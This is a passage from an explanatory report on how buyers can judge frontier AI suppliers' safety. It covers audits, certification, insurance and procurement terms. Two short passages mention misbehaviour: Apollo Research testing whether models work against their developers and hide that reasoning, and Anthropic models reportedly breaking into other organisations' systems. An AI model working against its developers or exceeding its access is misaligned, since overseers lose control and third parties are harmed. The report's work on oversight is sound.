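| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

(Some percentages come from adding up the study's estimated effects. The last row also assumes that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as being over it.)

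Under the old system, a favourable report was weak evidence, raising the estimated chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56 to 66 per cent. Under the reformed system, a favourable report raised it from 62 to 92 per cent.

The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which made plants appear to comply without looking suspiciously good. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors in the old system reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, but repeat visits found only 41 per cent were. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while only 19 per cent of repeat readings fell in that range. The reform didn't eliminate the practice, since 39 per cent of auditors' readings still fell in that range, against 14 per cent of repeat readings.

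Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution when they worked under the reformed rules, which suggests that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had good reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants at least once.

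The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself. They also argue that each change depends on the others to work. Without checks, a plant could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would continue to bring auditors business.

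### Which parts would work for AI?

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Suppliers could each pay a fixed levy to a body that none of them controls, and that body could hire the auditors. Insurers, regulators or large customers could contribute too. Auditors would still need access from the supplier, whoever pays them, so the rules would have to specify what access suppliers must give.

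Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the study, all certified to do much the same job. Evaluators of frontier AI specialise. Apollo Research tests for deception, for example, and SecureBio tests for biological risks, so a lottery could assign a biology specialist to look for deception in training records. An independent body could instead choose among qualified auditors for each task and move them between suppliers every few years.

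Suppliers may reasonably object to an auditor who has recently worked in a rival's offices and knows its secrets. But a supplier that can veto auditors can keep rejecting them until it gets a lenient one. Other objections are political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Buyers who distrust that movement may want a second auditor without ties to it.

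AI audits would need more frequent repeat checks than the Gujarat audits. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an auditor who invented ten readings had only an 11 per cent chance that none would be checked. An AI auditor may write only one report on each supplier, so at the same rate a false report would go unchecked 80 per cent of the time. In a market this small, a second team should probably repeat part of every audit. It could rerun tests on a saved copy of the model, but interviews are harder to repeat because staff may have compared notes by then.

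Paying auditors for accuracy can backfire if the payment scheme is poorly designed. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han model a market in which a government decides how to reward private organisations for inspecting AI companies. If inspectors are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies can learn to behave well with thorough inspectors and cut corners with lax ones, so the thorough inspectors find nothing and go unrewarded. Bova and colleagues would reward inspectors unless they are found to have missed something they should have caught.

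Suppose a thorough auditor spends $300,000 more on each audit than a lax one, and suppliers behave well only under the thorough one. The lax auditor catches one violation in five. If the only reward is a $1 million bounty for each violation caught, the lax auditor earns $200,000 on average, while the thorough one has no violations to catch and earns nothing. Now suppose both receive $1 million but forfeit it if a missed violation comes to light, as half of them do. The lax auditor keeps $600,000 on average, less than the $700,000 the thorough one has left after its extra costs. If only a quarter of missed violations came to light, the lax auditor would keep $800,000 and again earn more than the thorough one, so the scheme depends on someone checking the auditors' work.

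The evidence from Gujarat is a better guide to how AI auditors would report than to how AI suppliers would respond. The regulator there could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas an AI supplier with a bad audit mainly risks losing customers, and many of them might stay.

### What have the suppliers agreed to?

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

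At a meeting with officials on 3 December, each company agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

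Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Under the reported terms, a few weeks of testing through an API and a year inside the company might both count as audits. The auditor reports to the company's directors, and accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish anything for customers.

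Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only signatories that have named outside evaluators so far. Both link these appointments to the accord, but they had also made separate pledges. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There is also little oversight of the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges that the accord has a giant loophole and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is reasonable. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and AI has no equivalent. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law,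 and would let people report their misconduct.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and tools and systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

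METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR, an independent evaluator, can read that material and publish its conclusions. This arrangement is a fairly good answer to the objection that audits would expose a supplier's secrets. Buyers must then take METR's word for some of the evidence, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to make it look good.

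METR is the only organisation with this much access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lower tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lower tier, so buyers should give its favourable results less weight, even if its work is just as good, because Anthropic could have blocked unfavourable ones.

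Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, which Anthropic itself had used as a comparison. Krell is right that six people can't review everything, but they can choose a few important decisions at random and follow each one from start to finish. Their findings would then give some evidence about the decisions they didn't examine.

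### Evaluators inside OpenAI

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November have narrower terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes them in detail.

A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether the models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.

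The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them, so thezvi considers its role closer to contract work than to an audit. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hopes its client will buy it has a reason to judge that client leniently, so the refusal is somewhat reassuring.

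thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, which was for access like an employee's. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and there are limits on which staff they can talk to. None of the four will primarily check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make similar criticisms. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack, so they know how such arrangements work in practice.

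Publication rules matter as much as access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

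| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | What the auditor can examine | What customers may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company hires its own | The company's controls, monitoring and detection; depth of access not specified | No reported duty to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly everything its own risk assessors can | METR's reports, with limited redactions |
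| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Results that Anthropic permits |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Findings, except on models for internal use only |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | A lottery, with fees from a central pool | All the required pollution readings | None directly; the regulator received the reports |

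On these terms, METR's reports on Anthropic should be the most informative for buyers. Letting outsiders see internal records and publish bad news is riskier for a careless supplier than for a careful one, so Anthropic's offer to do this is some evidence of safety. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep giving METR access. Organisations that test frontier AI generally rely on a mix of charitable grants and payments from AI companies, so buyers should also ask who funds each evaluator.

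An audit report's list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get may be more useful than its overall verdict. Financial auditors who can't get the records they need have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Buyers can apply the same rule to AI. If a supplier withholds its incident records without a good reason, a favourable report on the rest of the company shouldn't reassure buyers about incidents.

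## What do certificates and insurance add?

An audit report on a frontier supplier helps only buyers who can understand it. In certification, a third party studies the evidence and publishes a statement that a product or company meets a set standard. Even a small firm can check that statement in a few minutes. But the statement omits details such as how comfortably the supplier passed, which tests it nearly failed and what the examiner did not cover.

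Insurance condenses the safety evidence even more than a certificate does, into a price or a refusal to insure. But an insurer has to pay if it misjudges a supplier, while a certifier usually doesn't.

### How much a pass mark reveals

In this example, four suppliers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Buyers know the four scores, but not which supplier has which. A certifier can measure the scores exactly and decides how much to publish. The table shows the score buyers would then expect from each supplier.

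| What the certifier publishes | Supplier with 20 | With 40 | With 60 | With 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pass mark of 50 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Pass mark of 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Grades: A from 70, B from 50, C below 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Exact scores | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Buyers learn nothing from a certificate that everyone gets, as with a pass mark of 10, or that nobody gets, as with a pass mark of 90. They learn more from grades than from any single pass mark.

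Suppliers may also change their quality to suit the standard. If the pass mark is 60, a supplier that scores 40 has a reason to improve, but one that scores 80 could cut its safety spending until it scored 60 and still keep its certificate.

*Coarse Grades* contrasts two American appliance labels. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while EnergyGuide is compulsory and gives a large appliance's exact energy use and expected cost. The paper adds that certifiers who issue pass-or-fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential. A buyer of AI can at least ask the supplier for the results behind its certificate.

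### Why a lone certifier may reveal little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose buyers pay each of the same four suppliers its expected score, in thousands of dollars, and they assume a score of 20 for any supplier without a certificate. With a pass mark of 10, all four can get certified and sell at 50. Each will pay up to 30 for the certificate, because buyers would otherwise assume it scored 20 and pay only that much. The certifier earns up to 120 and buyers learn nothing. If the certifier published exact scores instead, it could earn at most 80, from a fee of 40 that only the two best suppliers would pay.

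Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a rival certifier offers to publish exact scores for a fee of 5, and the first certifier cuts its fee to zero. The supplier with 80 switches because it now keeps 75 instead of 50. Unravelling then leads the suppliers with 60 and 40 to switch too, and buyers can identify all four.

Later work qualifies the result about monopoly certifiers. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that when producers choose how much quality to provide, a monopoly certifier gives buyers noisy signals of that quality. The certifier has a reason to reveal something because producers won't pay for quality that nobody can see. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a public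 authority could improve matters by raising the standard. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose and tests fewer of them. The case in which sellers choose the test is probably closer to frontier AI, where suppliers largely decide which tests to take.

### Shopping for the easiest certifier

Competition among certifiers helps only if buyers know how strict each one is. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models credit rating agencies that compete on fees and strictness. One sets a high standard and the other a minimal one, so buyers can infer something about a seller's quality from which one it chooses. If buyers can't tell the two certificates apart, a careless supplier will choose the easier certifier, and a safe supplier has no reason to pay for the stricter one.

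Repeated attempts at certification cause a similar problem. Suppose a safe supplier passes an examination 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent, and buyers think the two types are equally common. If each supplier gets one attempt, a certificate raises the chance that its holder is safe from 50 to 82 per cent. If suppliers can try five equally strict certifiers and publish only a pass, a careless supplier will get a certificate 67 per cent of the time. The chance that a certified supplier is safe is then only 60 per cent. A public register of all attempts, including failures, would let buyers take repeated attempts into account.

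### The website seals that worse sites displayed

Commercial websites once paid for seals meant to show visitors they could trust the site. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

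| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, had certified about 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less when they saw the seal. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and also when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which SiteAdvisor could fail on more grounds.

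Edelman blames weak checks and poor incentives. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year, so it earned money only when it certified a site. It reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything.

In its reply, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to make changes. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. If operators of the worst sites were the most eager to get a seal, their sites could improve a little and still be worse than average.

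Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose tests covered things that TRUSTe's rules didn't, such as how much email a site sent. A certified site could therefore fail his test without breaking TRUSTe's rules. This partly defends TRUSTe, but visitors probably thought the seal meant more than it did.

The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose from zero among the 28 sites certified in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members made the seal credible and that less reputable companies then took advantage of it. He had to assume that each site's earlier conduct matched its later conduct.

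BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, and its members look better than average. But only three of them were bad sites, so the difference isn't statistically significant, and the estimate reverses for sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants. Thorough checks should be much easier with half a dozen frontier suppliers than with thousands of websites.

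### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. A certified company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies audit the companies. CEPA, a policy research centre, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM among the certified companies.

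The three leading suppliers all have a certificate, so having one doesn't help buyers choose between them. The certificates differ somewhat in what they cover. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says its management system covers its consumer and business products and models. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Anthropic (2025) says its certificate covers its AI management system.

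Google Cloud also notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". One supplier could release a model that leaks a file once in 10,000 tasks, while another could require a rate no higher than once in a million. Both could keep their certificates if they followed a proper process and recorded their decisions. Anthropic had held its certificate for over a year when its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The break-ins don't prove that Anthropic violated the standard, because a company can manage risks in an orderly way and still have serious accidents.

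A large supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should expect buyers to ask why. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says that the company "references" ISO/IEC 42001. Any company can refer to a standard without being audited against it, so a buyer should ask xAI whether it has a certificate and what the certificate covers.

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is closer to a test of behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote it. It has more than 50 requirements for AI agents, covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says that certification typically takes four to eight weeks and names the coding assistant Cursor as a holder. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its own certificate in May.

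| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | How a company manages AI | A particular agent product |
| Tests of behaviour | The company chooses and runs its own | AIUC tests the agent every quarter |
| Who approves the auditors | Outside accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| What buyers still don't know | How often the models fail | How the supplier of the underlying model trains and protects it |

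Neither certificates nor insurance shows that a frontier model itself is safe. A safe agent may run on a model that would be dangerous elsewhere, because the agent's maker can add filters and limit the agent's permissions. The maker may also switch models after the audit. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The vendor chooses which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent".

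The vendor also chooses its auditor, which endangers the auditor's independence in the ways described earlier. Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Making certificates easier to get would bring AIUC more customers. AIUC's founders answer that it has a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost it money.

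How much certificates and insurance add depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. If another company bears most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to refuse a weak applicant. Buyers could ask what share of each claim AIUC pays.

### What a supplier gains under SB 813

California has set up a more public form of verification. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Buyers may therefore have to wait more than a year for the first one to be recognised. CIO Dive reports that Newsom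 also signed AB 1405, which creates the state register of AI auditors.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any supplier to undergo verification. A supplier can pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The assessor must report each year on its methods and any changes to its funding, and explain anything it redacts. It doesn't have to publish its findings about a supplier, and the state doesn't endorse the systems that the assessor reviews.

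The main legal benefit to a supplier comes if someone sues over harm. In such a case, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given suppliers much more protection, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise.

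Suppose a supplier expects one $100 million lawsuit every ten years and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it. An audit that reduces that chance to 35 per cent saves the supplier an expected $500,000 a year. If the audit also earns a legal presumption that reduces the chance to 15 per cent, the expected saving is $2.5 million a year. A moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so in this example a yearly audit would pay for itself in legal protection only with the presumption.

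But the presumption would also have attracted careless suppliers. A supplier that expected five such lawsuits in ten years would gain $12.5 million a year from the presumption, five times as much as the safer supplier. If careless suppliers could pass verification, the certificate would have the same problem as TRUSTe's seal, and injured people would find it harder to win compensation. Removing the presumption made verification less valuable to suppliers, but it also reduced the harm a lenient verifier could do.

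The final text also dropped a second, higher standard, which could have given buyers more information than a single pass. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version with one standard for systems that complied with the law and another for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements.

### What an insurer's price reveals

An insurer puts its own money behind its judgement. If *p* is the chance of a bad failure in a year, *L* is the loss and *m* is the insurer's margin for costs and profit, the premium is roughly

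premium = *p* × *L* × (1 + *m*).

In the earlier example of suppliers that promise to pay for harm, the safe supplier had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss and the careless one a 7 per cent chance. An insurer that could tell them apart and added a 40 per cent margin would charge $7,000 to cover the safe supplier and $98,000 to cover the careless one. A buyer who saw the two quotes wouldn't need to understand either model. An insurer may also be better able than a supplier to pay a large claim.

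An insurer that can't tell a safe supplier from a careless one has the same problem as a buyer of used cars. It might charge both $52,500, based on their average risk. The safe supplier expects to lose only $5,000, so it may well decline the cover. The insurer is then left with the careless supplier and has to raise the price to $98,000. So a supplier without insurance may be safer than one with it, or may be rich enough to bear its own losses.

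Insurers can reduce this problem by inspecting before they quote. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the audit institute AVERI, expects insurers to demand independent evaluations from AI companies and from firms that rely heavily on AI. AIUC helps fund AVERI, so it may benefit if he is right. But insurers have a good reason to want the evidence, and they can refuse to cover a supplier that won't provide it.

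Some dedicated policies already exist. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI models that perform worse than promised. AgentInsured EU, a website about this market and not a strong source, reports that in February 2026 the voice-generation company ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy tied to AIUC-1. It also reports that AIUC runs over 5,000 simulated attacks on an agent before deciding. If an agent survived 5,000 independent attacks, that would rule out a success rate above about 6 in 10,000 for attacks of the same kind, but it would provide much less evidence about attacks that nobody had thought to simulate.

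Other insurers are limiting their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Buyers can infer that some insurers find AI risks hard to price. But because an insurer can add these exclusions whichever model the customer uses, they don't show that one supplier is worse than another. Buyers should check whether their existing policies still cover AI risks.

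### Why few suppliers make AI hard to insure

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are hopeful about insurance and point to cyber insurers, which charge more or refuse cover when a company's defences are weak. They also list obstacles to insuring AI, including opaque models, unsettled liability law, and failures that spread because many companies use the same model.

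Correlated losses are an especially serious problem in a concentrated market. Imagine an insurer that covers 10,000 customers of one supplier, each with a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year and will rarely have more than 65. If every loss comes from a single flaw in the shared model, the insurer has no claims in 199 years out of 200, but in the other year it has 10,000 claims and owes $10 billion.

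Spreading the customers over more suppliers reduces the largest possible claim. If the 10,000 customers were divided equally among 30 suppliers, one supplier's flaw would cost the insurer about $333 million, compared with $3.3 billion if there were only three suppliers. The benefit is smaller if different suppliers' models share the same weaknesses.

Shared failures also make it harder to learn from past losses. If losses were independent, an insurer with 10,000 customers could distinguish a safe supplier with a 0.5 per cent annual risk from a careless one with a 7 per cent risk within a year, because it would expect 50 claims in the first case and 700 in the second. If all customers fail together, 10,000 customers provide no more information than one. Ten years would then pass without a claim 95 per cent of the time with the safe supplier and 48 per cent of the time with the careless one.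 After ten such years, an insurer that initially thought the supplier equally likely to be safe or careless would put the chance that it was safe at 66 per cent, and the supplier would have replaced its model many times by then.

Insurers can protect themselves by limiting their total payout. Tomei and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of a very large loss to investors. A low limit makes the premium less informative, just as a cap makes a supplier's promise weaker evidence. If an insurer will never pay more than $50 million, its premium reflects the danger of ordinary claims but very little of the danger of a $10 billion failure.

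Premiums also depend on how the customer uses AI. A hospital may pay more than a marketing firm even if the hospital's model is safer. A buyer can allow for this by asking one insurer to quote for the same agent, doing the same work, on two different models. If the quotes differ, the insurer thinks one model is riskier, and the buyer can ask for its evidence. If the quotes are the same, the insurer may be unable to tell which model is safer.

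## Can procurement rules turn buyers' demands into evidence?

An insurer can refuse to cover a supplier that won't provide evidence of safety, and a buyer can refuse to buy from it. For most buyers this threat is too weak to work, because the supplier would lose very little if they left.

### Why one customer rarely gets an answer

In the hypothetical market used earlier, the safe supplier earns $10,000 a year from each customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a customer that never leaves is worth $100,000. If opening its records to a customer's examiners would cost the supplier $200,000 in staff time and legal review, it would do better to let that customer go. But fifty customers that ask together are worth $5 million, and the same $200,000 of work would satisfy all of them.

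Most customers couldn't afford the examination anyway. Suppose a buyer knows that one of two suppliers is safe and the other careless, but not which, and both charge the same price. A bad failure would cost the buyer $1 million, and the chance of one is 0.5 per cent a year with the safe supplier and 7 per cent with the careless one. Choosing the careless supplier costs an extra $65,000 a year on average, so a buyer who picks at random can expect to lose half that, $32,500 a year.

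An evaluation of both suppliers would identify the safe one, but it costs $400,000 and is out of date after a year. No single buyer would pay $400,000 to save $32,500. If fifty buyers share the cost, each pays $8,000 and has a net saving of $24,500.

The trouble is that a buyer who doesn't pay may still hear the result.

| Buyers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each buyer who doesn't pay |
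|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8,000 | $24,500 | – |
| 49 | $8,163 | $24,337 | $32,500 |
| 13 | $30,769 | $1,731 | $32,500 |
| 12 | $33,333 | A loss of $833, so they don't go ahead | $0 |

Economists call this free-riding. The group could settle on thirteen payers, since the evaluation would not go ahead if any of them withdrew. But every buyer would rather be one of the 37 who don't pay, so they may all wait for somebody else to start.

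Buyers can agree that nobody pays for the evaluation unless all fifty sign up. This prevents free-riding, but a single refusal stops the evaluation. They can also keep the results to themselves, although outsiders may infer them from which supplier the group chooses. It is probably easier to collect the money through something buyers already pay for, such as trade association membership.

Governments already pool their demand. One purchasing office can negotiate for many agencies, and taxes pay for the evaluation whether or not each agency would have chosen to contribute. A government also has a reason to count harm to other people, which the $32,500 in the example excludes.

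### What each contract term reveals

Test results are most useful when they concern the version of the model that the buyer will run. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, it doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it.

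An ordinary customer using the model through an API has less control, because the supplier can change the model after the customer has tested it. Suppose the customer completes 30,000 tasks without a bad failure, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 if the model stayed the same throughout. If the supplier changed the model twice without telling anyone, perhaps only 10,000 of those tasks involved the current version, enough to rule out only rates above three in 10,000. Requiring suppliers to announce changes therefore makes the customer's other evidence more useful.

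Each term that could produce evidence has a version that produces none.

| Contract term | What it can reveal | How a supplier can comply on paper only | Wording that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results for the version delivered | Known weaknesses of the product in use | Report on a similar version, or choose the tests after seeing the scores | Name the version, settings and tests before the supplier runs them |
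| Right to test | Failures on the buyer's own work | Allow so few requests that rare failures never appear | Set a minimum number of test requests |
| Right to audit | Release decisions, security, incident records | Offer a certificate instead, or select the files | Let the auditor select the files |
| Notice of model changes | Which of the buyer's evidence is out of date | Call every change minor | List the changes that count, and keep the old version available for a fixed period |
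| Notice of incidents | How often things go wrong and how fast the supplier notices | Define "incident" narrowly, or start the clock when the investigation ends | Include near misses, and start the clock at the first alert |
| Remedies | How many failures the supplier expects | Offer a small credit against the next bill | Tie the payment to the customer's loss |
| Right to leave | Whether the supplier thinks customers will stay without being tied in | Permit exit but require a year's notice or return data in an unusable format | Allow exit soon after a serious incident, with help in moving |

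A buyer learns even less from a small credit than from the capped payments described earlier. On a contract worth $90,000 a year, a credit of 10 per cent of one month's fee is $750. A careless supplier with a 7 per cent chance of failure would expect to pay about $53 a year.

A right to audit produces evidence only if customers use it. Few small customers could afford an audit, so a supplier can grant the right to hundreds of them with little risk of being audited. The right becomes valuable if the contract lets those customers jointly appoint one auditor. Confidentiality clauses often stop customers from showing each other what they found. A buyer with some bargaining power could ask for permission to share its results with the supplier's other customers. It would lose nothing by doing so, and customers with less power would benefit.

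The right to leave is useful mostly because it helps a buyer enforce the other terms. A buyer that can't leave has no good response when the supplier ignores a request for test results.

### Which government rules ask for safety evidence?

American federal agencies follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closest to requiring evidence of safety. Before an agency uses AI for a "high-impact" purpose, one with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, it must test the system, assess its likely effects and arrange to monitor it. An agency that can't inspect the model can send it questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. The second method is weaker because the supplier sees the test data. These requirements apply only to high-impact uses, so an agency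 could buy the same model for drafting letters without meeting them.

M-25-22, a companion memorandum on purchasing, mainly tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, to stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's consent, and to favour American products. Its terms on moving data and models between suppliers also make it easier to leave a careless one. M-26-04, issued in December 2025 to enforce a presidential order against ideological bias, added that agencies buying language models should get documents such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and a model or system card. These documents may help an agency judge safety, but the memorandum doesn't set a safety standard for the model.

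A draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have gone into every AI contract of the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) lists the clause's requirements on the source of the AI, intellectual property, data use, management of changes and performance standards. The clause would also have overridden the supplier's commercial terms. Its requirements on changes and performance could have produced evidence about safety.

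After companies objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period. On 17 June it published a revision with a narrower title, about safeguarding data within large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version lets suppliers leave trade secrets out of required documentation and gives them a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Even if GSA adopts it, buyers will learn more about how suppliers handle government data than about how their models behave.

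The March 2025 edition of the model contract clauses for public buyers in the European Union has a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements, including those for risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and gives the buyer a right to audit. But the clauses are voluntary, and they bind only the company that signs the contract, which may be an intermediary with no right to inspect the developer of the underlying model.

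British guidance requires less. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, includes optional questions for public bodies to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their tenders or will use it to deliver the service. The government's *AI Playbook*, from the same month, advises departments on buying AI. Neither document sets out standard safety results that every supplier must provide.

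| Rule | Status | Does it require evidence about safety? | Other main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
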